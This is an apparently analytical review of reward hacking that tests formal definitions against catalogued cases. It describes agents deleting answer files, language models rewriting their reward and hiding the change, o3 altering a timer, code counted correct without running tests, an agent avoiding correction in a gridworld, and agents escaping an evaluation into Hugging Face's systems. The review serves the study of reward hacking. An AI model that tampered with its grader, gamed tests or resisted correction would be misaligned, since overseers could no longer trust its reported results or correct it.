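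In another exploit from the same project, some hiders got rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner at the right angle, so that it went through the wall. This case is easier to judge because any corrected version of the game would surely keep walls solid, whereas letting agents push themselves along in midair was a decision about how they move.

The hiders are also part of the seekers' environment, so the seekers' transition model changes whenever the hiders learn something. Box surfing became less useful once the hiders started locking boxes, though small teams often ran out of time to lock them all. A policy can therefore do well under one transition model and badly under another even if the physics has no bugs.

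### Two StarCraft exploits and how to fix them

Both approaches can describe the StarCraft agents that ran out of their area of control, which let the game's built-in AI take over the battle. Suppose agents that fight win 60% of their battles, while the built-in AI wins 80% for agents that run away. If the true reward counts only wins under the agents' own control, running away scores 0, so the written reward is hackable. If we keep the written reward and compare the game with a version in which units outside the area stand idle, running away scores 0 in that version, so the transition models are exploitable. Both descriptions involve the same two policies with the same scores.

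Dharna and colleagues classify this case by its fix, but changing the boundary and penalizing the agents for leaving aren't quite interchangeable. In the example, running away would still be the better strategy if the penalty were smaller than 0.2 wins, while changing the boundary removes the option. A similar problem arises in hide-and-seek, where agents received a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the play area. Hiding successfully for a whole game earns 144 points, so a single penalty wouldn't have stopped the hiders from running away. The penalty presumably applied at every step they spent outside.

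The same ambiguity affects the agents that let enemies' shields recover in order to shoot them down again. Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shields. Killing it directly earns 150 for damage, while letting the shields recover ten times first earns 650. The designers could stop rewarding damage to recovered shields or turn off the recovery. If they turned off the recovery, the rule that Dharna and colleagues apply to the boundary would classify this as a flawed environment.

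A better test seems to be whether the exploited feature belongs to what the designers were trying to reproduce. Shields that recover are a normal part of StarCraft, so turning them off would make the environment less accurate, and the fault is in the reward. Handing control to the built-in AI at an invisible boundary comes from the training software, so there the fault is in the environment. This test sorts the cases the same way as the original grouping, but it doesn't depend on which fix was easier to program.

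### Bugs as failures of abstraction

Krakovna and colleagues argue that these cases are relevant to real systems, even though the real world has no simulator bugs, because the underlying problem is a failure of abstraction. The walker's task went wrong because its designers made a false assumption about the simulator's physics. The designer of a system that manages real traffic might similarly assume that the routing software has no security holes. Designers often don't notice such assumptions, and they are likely to make more of them as tasks become more complex.

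Under the 2022 definition, whether the cleaning robot's attic-only reward is hackable depends on the robot's battery capacity, so a designer who underestimates that capacity will wrongly conclude that the reward is safe, even without a simulator.

An experiment on physical hardware supports the reply. Dharna and colleagues describe how Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, on a real circuit board. They deliberately left out capacitors, which such circuits usually need. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score by using the board's metal tracks as an antenna and amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The scoring rule rewarded any signal of the right kind, whether or not the circuit generated it.

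But the Doom and traffic examples fail in different ways. The fireball trick stops working when the controller is moved out of the learned model, so the agent plays badly. An exploit of a flaw in real traffic software would keep working, so the agent would keep earning reward while doing damage. The July 2026 incident in which agents broke out of an OpenAI evaluation and into Hugging Face's systems was this more serious kind of failure. Comparing two transition models suits Doom, where training and use happen in different environments. The traffic system would act only in the real environment, so the 2022 definition applies to it directly, provided somebody knows about the flaw.

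## Cases that interfere with the reward signal

Some catalogued systems scored well by interfering with how software calculated their score. In one entry, a program deleted the file of correct answers that its output was supposed to match. Researchers call this *reward tampering*, but they disagree about whether it is a separate problem from reward hacking or a form of it.

### True and observed rewards

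Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe every kind of faulty reward with a single function. Each state s has a true reward R(s), but the agent receives only an observed reward R̂(s). A *corruption function* C links the two:

R̂(s) = C(s, R(s)).

In most states, C leaves the reward unchanged. In one hypothetical example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C turns any true reward there into the maximum. In the boat race, C raises the reward only in the lagoon. An agent that takes over its own reward channel also fits the model, because the observed reward differs greatly from the true reward in every state after the takeover.

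The observed reward is a proxy, so the 2022 definition of hackability applies to it directly. The 2017 paper deals with a different problem, in which an agent must work out the true reward from observations that may be wrong. It measures success by *regret*, how much less true reward the agent collects than the best policy for that environment would.

Suppose the robot can spend its time in the shower or the kitchen, and it observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. These observations may be accurate, or both may be reversed, so that the true reward is 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. The robot has the same evidence in both cases, so it behaves the same way. If it spends a share p of its time in the shower, its regret per step is 1 − p in the first case and p in the second. One of these is always at least 0.5, which is half the regret of the worst possible robot.

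The general proof works the same way. For every environment, there is another in which each true reward R becomes 1 − R but the agent observes the same things. A policy's true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 per step, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. If every kind of corruption is possible, no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half of the largest possible regret.

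### What an agent needs to learn the true reward

An agent can choose a bad state even when most rewards are accurate. Suppose there are ten states with rewards from 0.1 to 1, at most two of them are corrupt, and the agent can move anywhere and stay there. It visits all ten and settles in the one with an observed reward of 1. That state may really be worth 0.1, while the state that looked worst is worth 1, in which case the agent gets 0.9 less per step than it could have.

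Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can perform this badly even if it treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. The agent learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state, so it can't use observations from other states to detect a corrupt reward.

The problem becomes solvable if the agent can learn about one state while it is in another. For example, someone in the kitchen could tell the robot that standing in the shower is worthless. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward in either of two situations:

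- It can observe that reward from a state known to be safe.
- It can observe that reward from more than 2q states, so that the accurate observations outnumber the corrupt ones.

The table shows the difference for the two-room robot when at most one room is corrupt.

| What the robot observes | Possible true rewards (kitchen, shower) |
|---|---|
| Kitchen 0 from the kitchen, shower 1 from the shower | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
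| Kitchen 0 and shower 1 from both rooms | (0, 1) |

In the second row, any other answer would require both rooms to be corrupt. If the rooms had disagreed, the robot would have needed a third room.

This result assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state it is learning about. That assumption is reasonable for a sensor that fails in the shower. But the result doesn't help with a badly designed score, such as the one in the boat race, which overvalues the lagoon wherever the boat is.

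When the agent has no such outside information, choosing at random can help. A *quantilizing* agent visits every state, then settles in a random one whose observed reward is above a threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 states, one is corrupt, and rewards are spread evenly enough that about 32 states have a true reward of at least 0.968. With a threshold of 0.968, the agent has at most about a 1 in 32 chance of picking the corrupt state, and its regret is at most about 0.06 per step.

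The random choice has to be between different sources of reward, though. If a boat could circle the lagoon in hundreds of slightly different ways, choosing at random among high-scoring policies would usually still yield one that circles.

### When an agent gains by changing its reward

The corrupt-reward model doesn't explain why an agent would cause the corruption. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study this question with *causal influence diagrams*, which have a node for each of the agent's actions, each reward and each other relevant variable, with arrows from causes to effects.

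An agent has an incentive to change something if it can do so and the change would increase its reward. This requires a path of arrows on the diagram from an action, through the thing that changes, to a reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee an incentive, because an arrow shows only that one thing could affect another.

The software that calculates a reward is usually part of the world the agent acts in. The diagram therefore has a path from action to reward function to later rewards, in addition to the path the designer wants, from action to state of the world to reward.

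The paper's main example is a gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds there. One square sets the reward for each diamond, and another sets the reward for each rock. Each reward is either +1 or −1, and the agent flips it by stepping on its square. The reward function wrongly favors rocks at first, but visiting the user corrects it. The table shows how five kinds of agent behave if they plan perfectly.

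| What the agent maximizes | What it does |
|---|---|
| Whatever reward it will actually receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Reward by its current function, allowing for later changes to its goal | Avoids the user and both squares, and collects rocks |
| Reward by its current function, ignoring later changes to its goal | Leaves the squares alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
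| The user's true reward, with the user's corrections as evidence | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |
| Reward by the function that would exist if a fixed, safe policy had been acting | Collects diamonds |

The second agent has no reason to make its future rewards larger, because it judges the future by its current reward function. But a corrected function would lead it to stop collecting rocks, so it avoids correction. The third agent plans as if its goal will never change, which removes the incentive to protect that goal. The drawback is that it also won't protect a good reward function from accidents.

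The fourth and fifth agents can plan ahead for corrections, but they may still try to get information by undesirable means, such as forcefully interrogating the user. The fourth also needs the designer to specify how the user's feedback relates to the true reward, because the agent never observes the true reward and so can't learn this relationship from data.

These conclusions depend on which arrows are missing from the diagram. For instance, they require that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect the reward function, an agent might gain by changing it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

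### Tampering with what the reward function sees

An agent can also change the reward function's input rather than the function itself. In another version of the gridworld, the reward function counts the diamonds visible in the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, which Everitt and colleagues compare to taping pictures to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then going to the goal area. Judging the future by the current reward function doesn't prevent this, because the function hasn't changed.

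One solution is to base the reward on everything the agent has seen and done. In the example, the reward function could give a reward only if the agent takes one step up, moves right and then stops. This proves that a suitable reward exists, but a designer who knew the right sequence could program those moves directly.

It might be more practical to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are. An agent has to keep track of the real diamonds to predict what it will see once the fakes are gone. The reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly, which could be difficult if they are stored in a large neural network. An agent that uses the same camera as its reward function also has some reason to keep the view accurate, since it needs the view to plan, but it loses that reason if the cameras are separate.

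### The dispute over gaming and tampering

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. That process includes people's feedback, the observations used to judge the agent, the reward function's code and the computer memory that holds the result. The paper's example of tampering is the video game *Super Mario World*, in which a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game and could, in theory, use it to increase the score.

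The distinction between gaming and tampering matters because a more accurate reward function can prevent gaming, but preventing tampering may require better protection for the software, hardware and feedback.

Skalse and colleagues instead treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and call the distinction "somewhat imprecise". They point out that a reward function could in principle prohibit all tampering, as long as the state records the effects of tampering. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, for example, the designer could subtract 100 from the reward whenever the agent stepped on one of the reward squares.

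But as Everitt and colleagues note, the original reward function can't penalize an agent after another function has replaced it. If stepping on a square replaced the whole function, the penalty of 100 would no longer apply.

I think both sides are right about different things. The 2022 definition does cover tampering if the policy set includes a policy that tampers and the state includes whatever that policy changes. But the result is the same whether the problem is a bad scoring rule or an unprotected file, so a designer can't use the definition to tell which one to fix.

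The causal approach also has a labeling problem. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a standard Markov decision process isn't enough to determine whether an agent tampered with its reward function. Someone must also specify which part of the environment is the reward function and what the designer assumed about it. The two squares in the gridworld count as a reward function only because the researchers labeled them that way. The paper isn't entirely consistent about the boundary between gaming and tampering. It first excludes gaming from reward tampering, but later describes tampering with the reward function's input as a kind of gaming.

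In a review of the master list written around January 2020, Victoria Krakovna distinguished gaming from tampering in a different way. Krakovna wrote that gaming happens when people design a reward incorrectly, and tampering when they implement it incorrectly or embed it in the environment. On this view, the boat race is gaming and exploiting a scoring bug in Qbert is tampering, so an agent can tamper without altering anything. For catalogued cases, it seems clearer to ask separately whether the reward was badly designed, whether it was badly implemented, and whether the system altered it.

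### Three cases from the catalogs

The rewards in these cases all had faulty implementations, but only one system clearly altered the way it was scored.

| Case | Badly designed? | Badly implemented? | Altered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert scoring bug | Not for measuring normal play | Yes | Unknown |
| Deleted answer file | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phantom crafting in Minecraft | No | Yes | Arguably, through its input |

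#### The Qbert scoring bug

One of the programs that Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved to play Qbert completed the first level and then began jumping between platforms, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers didn't know, the game didn't advance to the second level, the platforms blinked, and the score rose to nearly a million points before time ran out.

The trick was unreliable, as the same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in their starting conditions. The other eight games raised its average to 263,242, far above the averages of 16,673 and 5,137 for the networks from the other two training runs. A hypothetical network that always completed three levels and scored 50,000 would rank below this one on expected return, the proxy, but above it if the true reward is the number of levels completed.

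The fault appears to be in the game's implementation, since its designers surely didn't intend to award a million points for jumping around a finished level. There is no evidence that the program altered the scoring code or the memory holding the score, but nobody has explained the bug, so that remains possible. If the researchers only wanted high scores, the program did what they wanted, and they listed finding bugs among the strengths of their method.

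#### The deleted answer file

*Specification Gaming Examples* records that GenProg, a program-repair system, matched a file of trusted output by deleting that file and outputting nothing.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports that many programs with perfect scores suddenly appeared after several generations. One program had deleted the target files when it ran. Presumably, other programs that produced no output then also matched the missing files.

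If so, a program's score depended on what another program had done earlier. The 2022 definition assumes that each policy has a fixed expected return in a fixed environment, but here the score for "output nothing" rose from poor to perfect while the policy stayed the same. To apply the definition, we would have to include in the state whether the files exist, and either restore the files before each test or treat the whole evolutionary run as one process. Even if the files are restored before each test, the proxy is still hackable, because a program that deletes them and outputs nothing scores higher than one that gets most answers right.

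The rule was well designed, since matching trusted answers is a sensible test, but the implementation let programs delete the answers and accepted a missing file in the comparison. GenProg then altered the grader. In the causal model, this is closer to changing the reward function than changing its input, because the answer files defined what counted as correct. GenProg works by evolution, so the case shows that a system can tamper with its reward without understanding it.

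#### Phantom crafting in Minecraft

Dharna and colleagues describe an OpenAI project that trained an agent to imitate videos of people playing Minecraft, then trained it further with rewards for obtaining items. A glitch in the game's recipe menu could make an uncrafted item appear in the player's inventory. The item was unusable and the game didn't record it as crafted, but the reward function counted it as obtained.

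The agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way. Without a real table it couldn't make a wooden pickaxe, so it never reached the later items. Another version of the agent, trained further on the opening minutes of human games, didn't learn the trick. The researchers thought this version already knew how to craft basic items well enough to earn the later rewards, which it couldn't have earned with phantom items.

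Suppose the proxy reward gives 1 point for each item and the true reward gives 1 point for each usable item. An agent that makes a phantom table and stops gets 1 from the proxy and 0 from the true reward. An agent that makes a real table half the time gets 0.5 from both. The two rewards rank these agents in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. But an agent that makes a real table and then a pickaxe gets 2 from both. The first agent got stuck at the phantom table because it hadn't learned to craft, and would have earned more from both rewards by making the real table and pickaxe.

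Rewarding useful items was reasonable, but the implementation checked the inventory instead of the record of crafted items. Whether the agent interfered with the reward signal depends on how we describe the state. If the inventory is a report of what the player owns, the agent falsified that report, much as the robot hand did by moving in front of the camera. If the phantom item is part of the game's state, the reward function read the state correctly but rewarded the wrong thing. Checking the crafting record would solve the problem in either case.

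### Language models that altered their tests and timers

In the same review, Krakovna wrote that there were no real examples of an agent gaining control of its reward channel, probably because agents of the time had too few actions. The deleted answer file, which was already on the master list, is arguably an exception, although deleting the file gave GenProg only one way to get a perfect score and did not let it set its score freely.

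Language models that write and run code can take many more actions, and they often have access to the tests used to score them. Since 2024, researchers have documented several cases of interference, some in staged studies and others in ordinary evaluation or training.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, then gave them access to what looked like the code for their own training. The models rewrote their reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those they also tried to hide the change. A model without this training never rewrote its reward in 100,000 attempts. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, some models also edited tests they had been told to leave alone.

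The instructions in a staged study can determine whether tampering counts as hacking. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses several versions of a prompt. One asks the model to hack whenever it can, another says its only goal is to pass the grading script, and others prohibit hacking. If passing the script is the only goal, passing it by any means isn't a hack. Even the neutral version describes the hacks as things language models have done in training, so, as with a planted answer file, the results can't show whether a model would have discovered them on its own.

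Evaluations that weren't designed to provoke cheating provide better evidence of what models do by default. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 altered a timer so that its program always appeared fast. METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 attempts by o3 on one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 on a broader set. These figures include hacks that didn't involve altering a grader.

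In another case, a language model misled its grader without changing any files. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one model wrote programming puzzles and another labeled the skills they required, to collect puzzles for every combination of skills. The first model began adding comments that listed skills the code didn't need, and the second included those skills in its labels. The collection looked varied, although many of the puzzles were simple and had little to do with their labels. This was mostly a design flaw, because the model being judged wrote part of the evidence. The researchers fixed it by hiding the comments from the labeler.

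The case closest to the one Krakovna had in mind comes from ordinary training at OpenAI. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that a model learning to program had discovered ways to have its code counted as correct without running all the tests. Unlike the altered timer, this affected the reward used to train the model, so training reinforced the interference. The model still had only partial control of its reward channel, because it could obtain the reward for passing but couldn't choose its own reward.

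## Verdicts on cases that divide the definitions

Given a true reward and a reference policy, the definitions mostly give the same verdict on cases such as the boat race. For seven other catalogued cases, the definitions either give different verdicts or fit badly. Almost every imperfect proxy is hackable over the set of all stochastic policies, so the verdicts below use small policy sets that contain the exploit and a few plausible alternatives.

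### The text generator with a reversed reward

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the language model GPT-2 to continue excerpts from books in a positive and happy way. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, with people picking the best of four possible continuations. The language model trained on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)),

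where x is the excerpt, y is the continuation, r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and ρ is the original model. The second term is the usual KL penalty, which keeps the output coherent.

A change to the code then reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model in effect trained on −r with the usual penalty and its text stayed close to natural language. The instructions had told people to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

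In this case, the policy is the language model, and each episode is a single choice of continuation. With 24 tokens (short pieces of text) and a vocabulary of 50,257, there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations, a finite number. The proxy is −r and the true reward is r. The two rewards rank any two policies in opposite orders unless the policies tie, so they are as hackable as a pair of rewards can be under the 2022 definition.

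If the original model is the reference policy, training lowered the true return, as the correlated-proxy definition requires. But the correlation between −r and r is −1, so under this definition −r isn't a proxy and the result isn't reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude reversed rewards on purpose.

The penalty is harder to fit into the definitions, because they assume a reward that depends only on the state and action, and the penalty also depends on the policy's own probabilities. Leaving it out isn't quite right either, because Ziegler's team asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent, so it was part of the task.

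Suppose we subtract the penalty from both rewards. The original model scores 0 on both, since the researchers scaled r to average zero on its text. If obscene text has an average r of −3 and a penalty of 1, it scores 2 on the proxy and −4 on the true reward. Gibberish with an r of 0 and a penalty of 10 scores −10 on both. Both rewards now rank gibberish below the original model's text, but the proxy still ranks obscene text above it while the true reward ranks it below, so the proxy is still hackable. The correlation is still −1, because the penalty is zero when the original model writes the text.

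The same paper describes a subtler failure that the April 2024 copy of the master list leaves out. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarize text, the models copied whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. People preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. The researchers suspected that some people were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

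People's choices are a reasonable proxy for summary quality, so the correlated-proxy definition fits this case better than the bug. But copying probably wasn't hacking relative to the original model, since the number of accurate summaries in a sample of 30 Reddit posts rose from 6 to 26. It may well have been hacking relative to people who write good summaries in their own words.

### The empty list

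Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, describes the test that GenProg had to pass as "the output of sort is in sorted order". GenProg is an evolutionary search and doesn't act in an environment itself, so the natural choice of policy is the program it repairs. Each input list is a state and each output is an action. If the lists have a maximum length and contain numbers from a fixed range, the sets of states and actions are finite. The proxy reward is 1 if the output is sorted, and the true reward is 1 if the output is sorted and contains the same numbers as the input.

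A perfect sorting program and one that always outputs an empty list both get the highest possible proxy return. If the policy set contains only these two, the proxy is unhackable, because a tie isn't a reversal. The proxy misranks a pair only when the set also includes an imperfect program, such as the faulty one that GenProg started from. Formalizing the anecdote as a comparison between only the exploit and the intended behavior would therefore wrongly classify the proxy as unhackable.

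The correlated-proxy definition avoids this problem when the faulty program is the reference policy. The empty list and the perfect program both maximize the proxy, and the proxy is hackable if either is worse than the reference.

A second GenProg repair is harder to judge. The web server nullhttpd had a security hole in its POST function, which receives data from users, and GenProg closed the hole by removing the function. When a sixth test was added, GenProg produced a good repair. But if the owner cared mainly about security, the server without POST might be better than the original, and removing the function wouldn't be hacking relative to what the owner wanted.

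Weimer suggests checking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass a test. This is a practical way to look for hackability without writing down the whole true reward, because everyone agrees those programs are useless.

### Networks that learned the order of the food

*Specification Gaming Examples* describes neural networks that evolved to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, but did so by exploiting the alternating order of the data and learned nothing about the images. It cites *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015), but the networks in that paper didn't look at images. Eight inputs identified the food item, the network's output determined whether it ate the item, and two more inputs signaled reward or punishment afterward. The researchers chose at random which items were poisonous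 in each lifetime, so a network had to learn which were poisonous by eating them.

According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, nutritious and poisonous items always alternated at first. Networks with almost no connections scored well by reversing their most recent reward, which made them eat every other item without using the food inputs. The published experiment randomizes the order, which solved the problem.

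Here the policy is a network together with its learning rule, so the state must include what the network has experienced. The score was the share of correct decisions, which is also what the researchers wanted. The proxy and the true reward are the same function, so neither the 2022 definition nor the correlated-proxy definition detects a problem.

Writing a different true reward wouldn't help much. Once an honest network has learned which items are poisonous, it eats exactly what the alternating network eats. Apart from the honest network's early mistakes, the two have the same visit counts, so every reward function gives them the same return. A true reward could favor the honest network only by rewarding those mistakes.

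When items came in random order, the better of the two main groups of networks that Ellefsen and colleagues evolved had a median score of 0.94 out of 1. A network that ate every other item, whatever it was, would average 0.5 in random order but score 1 in alternating order if it started correctly. If a network that does distinguish the items scores about 0.94 in either order, it ranks above the other network in random order and below it in alternating order. Treated as transition models, the two orders are exploitable.

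### The photograph hidden in the map

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained one network to turn aerial photographs into street maps and another to turn maps into photographs. Training favored images that two discriminator networks classified as real, and accurate recovery of the original photograph after it was converted to a map and back. In one example, black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly in the reconstructed photograph, although the map showed that area as plain gray.

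The information was in a faint pattern. Adding random noise with a typical size of 3 brightness levels out of 256 spoiled the photograph about as much as noise could, and saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed the reconstruction.

We can treat CycleGAN as a reinforcement learning agent that takes two steps, first choosing a map and then a photograph. The policy is its two generators, and the proxy is the negative of the training loss. This proxy changes during training because the discriminators are also learning. The definitions need a fixed proxy, for instance the one given by the final discriminators.

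The researchers said they hoped the map's visible features would carry the information, but no pair of networks could fully succeed that way. Two photographs that differ only in the color of a roof have the same correct map, so a network that uses only the map's visible features can't recover both. As in the impossible programming tasks, the networks could get the best score only by cheating.

Whether the hidden pattern counts as a hack depends on why the user wanted the round trip. The pattern does no visible harm to a user who needs only a realistic map. If the user wants the map's visible features to determine the photograph, however, the true reward should penalize hidden patterns, and the proxy is hackable if that penalty outweighs the gain from better reconstruction. One could instead keep the reward and compress every map before the second step, which would make the case a comparison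 of transition models.

Security is another reason to object, because Chu and colleagues found that adding a similarly faint pattern to almost any map could make the second network produce a photograph of their choice.

The correlated-proxy definition is hard to apply because the untrained networks are useless as a reference policy. Someone would have to build an honest pair of networks to use as the reference, and the verdict would depend on how good that pair was.

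### The circuit that picked up radio signals

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell) describes an evolved oscillator that was a physical circuit. The policy is the configuration of the circuit's components, which evolution selected and which stayed fixed throughout the test. The proxy is the score for the output signal. The environment is the whole laboratory, including the computers whose radio signals the circuit amplified.

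Nobody could have written down the evolved circuit's environment as a finite decision process in advance. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) reports that the researchers needed exhaustive testing to find which part of the board was acting as the antenna. A state description that listed only the components and their connections would have left out the exploit.

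If the researchers would have accepted any steady signal, the circuit did what they wanted. If the circuit had to generate the signal itself, the proxy is hackable, because the radio scores higher than a weak oscillator that works unaided. One can also keep the score the same and compare two rooms, one with computers running nearby and one without. The radio would presumably fail in the second room, so the two transition models are exploitable, even though neither is a simulator.

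FoAM's *adaptive machines* calls the radio only the second physical device to acquire sensors by a process like natural evolution. The result was a success for research on how new sensors evolve, but it would have been a failure for someone who needed a portable oscillator.

### The robot hand in front of the camera

The master list attributes another well-known case to Paul Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on learning rewards from human judgments. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it.

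*Specification Gaming Examples* says this misled the human evaluator, whereas Skalse and colleagues say it misled the reward model. The difference matters because the case involves three rewards: whether the hand holds the object, whether a person watching the video thinks it does, and what the reward model predicts. If only the reward model was wrong, people could correct it by judging more videos of the new behavior. If people were wrong too, more judgments would make the problem worse, and a second camera would be a better solution.

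The proxy is hackable in either case. Suppose a clumsy hand grasps the object half the time and looks successful exactly when it succeeds, while hovering in front of the camera looks successful 90% of the time but never succeeds. Hovering then scores 0.9 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, and the clumsy hand scores 0.5 on both.

The definition can be used despite the person's limited view, as long as the state includes the positions of the hand, the object and the camera. Inconsistent judgments are a bigger difficulty. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, two people choosing the happiest of four continuations agreed only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Averaging can remove random disagreement, but in some experiments the team also retrained the reward model 19 times while the language model was learning, so there was no single proxy to compare with the true reward.

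Under the correlated-proxy definition, hovering is hacking relative to a human operator who can grasp the object. But the definition's recommended reference policy for a learned reward is the behavior that supplied the training data. If the first videos showed an untrained hand that almost never grasped anything, hovering was essentially no worse than that behavior. Hovering is then not hacking under the definition, although the catalog lists it as such.

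### Runners with odd gaits

The master list's example of running by hopping, diving and making "pigeon jumps" comes from a 2017 competition. *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (Kidziński, Mohanty et al., 2018) describes the task as making a simulated body with muscles and bones run as fast as possible through an obstacle course. The policy is the body's controller, the environment is the simulator and the proxy measures progress along the course. The task is an ordinary decision process, except that positions and speeds are continuous.

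If the goal was speed, the proxy matches it closely and an odd gait isn't a hack. But there is some evidence for another goal. *Learning to Run challenge* (2018), a paper about the same competition, has "physiologically accurate motion" in its subtitle and notes that successful controllers in older benchmarks typically had unnatural gaits. If the true reward is resemblance to human running, hopping may be a hack.

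But that would require hopping to score higher on the proxy than a more natural run. If a natural run would have been faster, the controller that learned to hop was a poor solution, and both rewards rank the natural run first. The catalog entry gives no speeds, so it doesn't show which was faster.

Human runners don't work well as the reference policy here. Their resemblance to human running hardly varies, so its correlation with speed is close to meaningless. Almost any simulated runner, even one with only a slight limp, would also score below them on this true reward.

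### No definition includes a loophole

Krakovna's test for including a behavior in the master list is whether it is clearly a hack, which relies on a person recognizing a loophole. Dharna and colleagues also describe AI systems exploiting loopholes in reward signals, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* compares evolution to lawyers who follow the letter of the law and ignore its spirit. None of the definitions compared here includes the idea of a loophole.

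The 2022 definition can't distinguish GenProg, which exploited a gap in a sensible test, from the text generator, which did exactly what its code rewarded. The definition uses only the returns of pairs of policies, and those can be the same in both cases. Suppose a faulty sorting program gets half the lists right and passes half the tests. It scores 0.5 on both the true reward and the proxy, while returning an empty list scores 0 on the true reward and 1 on the proxy. For the text generator, suppose the true reward is happiness, measured from 0 to 1, and the proxy is 1 minus happiness. If the original model scores 0.5 on happiness and obscene text scores 0, their proxy scores are 0.5 and 1, which gives the same four numbers.

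The correlated-proxy definition separates these two cases by the sign of the correlation, but it doesn't distinguish a loophole from a badly chosen weight. For example, training on Pan and colleagues' traffic proxy with too small a penalty for lane changes can count as reward hacking under the definition, although a weak penalty is barely a loophole.

A definition could also require behavior far outside what the reference policy does. The boat's circling and the empty list both meet this condition. Move 37 was also far from ordinary human play, but it wouldn't count because it didn't lower the true return. But this requirement would need a cutoff for "far", and it would still miss the networks that learned the order of the food, because their reward was correct.

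*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* suggests another ingredient: exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the intended task. That fits the empty list well but fits box surfing in hide-and-seek less well, since seekers discovered box surfing only after hundreds of millions of games.

### Verdicts on thirteen cases

The table's second and fourth columns compare the exploit with a plausible alternative, and the third names the reference policy. "No second model" means the case has no obvious second environment for comparison.

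| Case | Hackable (2022) | Hacking relative to a reference policy | Exploitable transition models | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generator | Yes | No; the correlation is negative | No second model | People's preferences are the true reward |
| Empty list | Yes | Yes; faulty program | No second model | The faulty program sorts some lists |
| Food order | No | No; any reference | Yes | Networks should choose correctly in any order |
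| CycleGAN | Yes | Yes; an honest pair of networks | Yes, if the second compresses maps | Hiding information outweighs better reconstruction |
| Evolved radio | No | No; any working circuit | Probably | The circuit should also work away from computers |
| Robot hand | Yes | Yes for a skilled operator, no for an untrained hand | No second model | The hand should really hold the object |
| Odd gaits | No | No; slower runners | No second model | The goal was speed |
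| Lego flip | Yes | Yes; an operator who can stack | No second model | The proxy rewards only the height of the bottom face |
| Boat race | Yes | Yes; human racers | No second model | The true reward is for racing and credits progress |
| Doom fireballs | No | No; random play | Probably | The goal was survival in the real game |
| Qbert scoring bug | Yes | Yes; a program that completes more levels | No second model | The goal was completing levels, not scoring points |
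| Deleted answer file | Yes | Yes; faulty program | No second model | Testers restore the file before each test |
| Move 37 | No | No; human players | No second model | The goal was winning |

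## How those who formalized reward hacking used the catalogued cases

A catalogued case tests a definition if someone formalizes the case, works out what the definition implies about it, and would count a wrong answer against the definition. No case can refute a definition outright, because authors can define a term however they like. But a definition meant to capture reward hacking can leave out behavior that everyone calls reward hacking, or include behavior that nobody does. Authors can also mention a case only to show that the problem is real, and then a different case would do just as well.

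### The bicycle and the soccer robot

Two of the oldest reinforcement learning cases on the master list had a formal treatment long before the list existed. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters. David Andre and Astro Teller had a similar problem with a soccer robot. They rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer, and it learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. They told the computer scientist Stuart Russell about this privately, according to *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, an early forum list by Stuart Armstrong.

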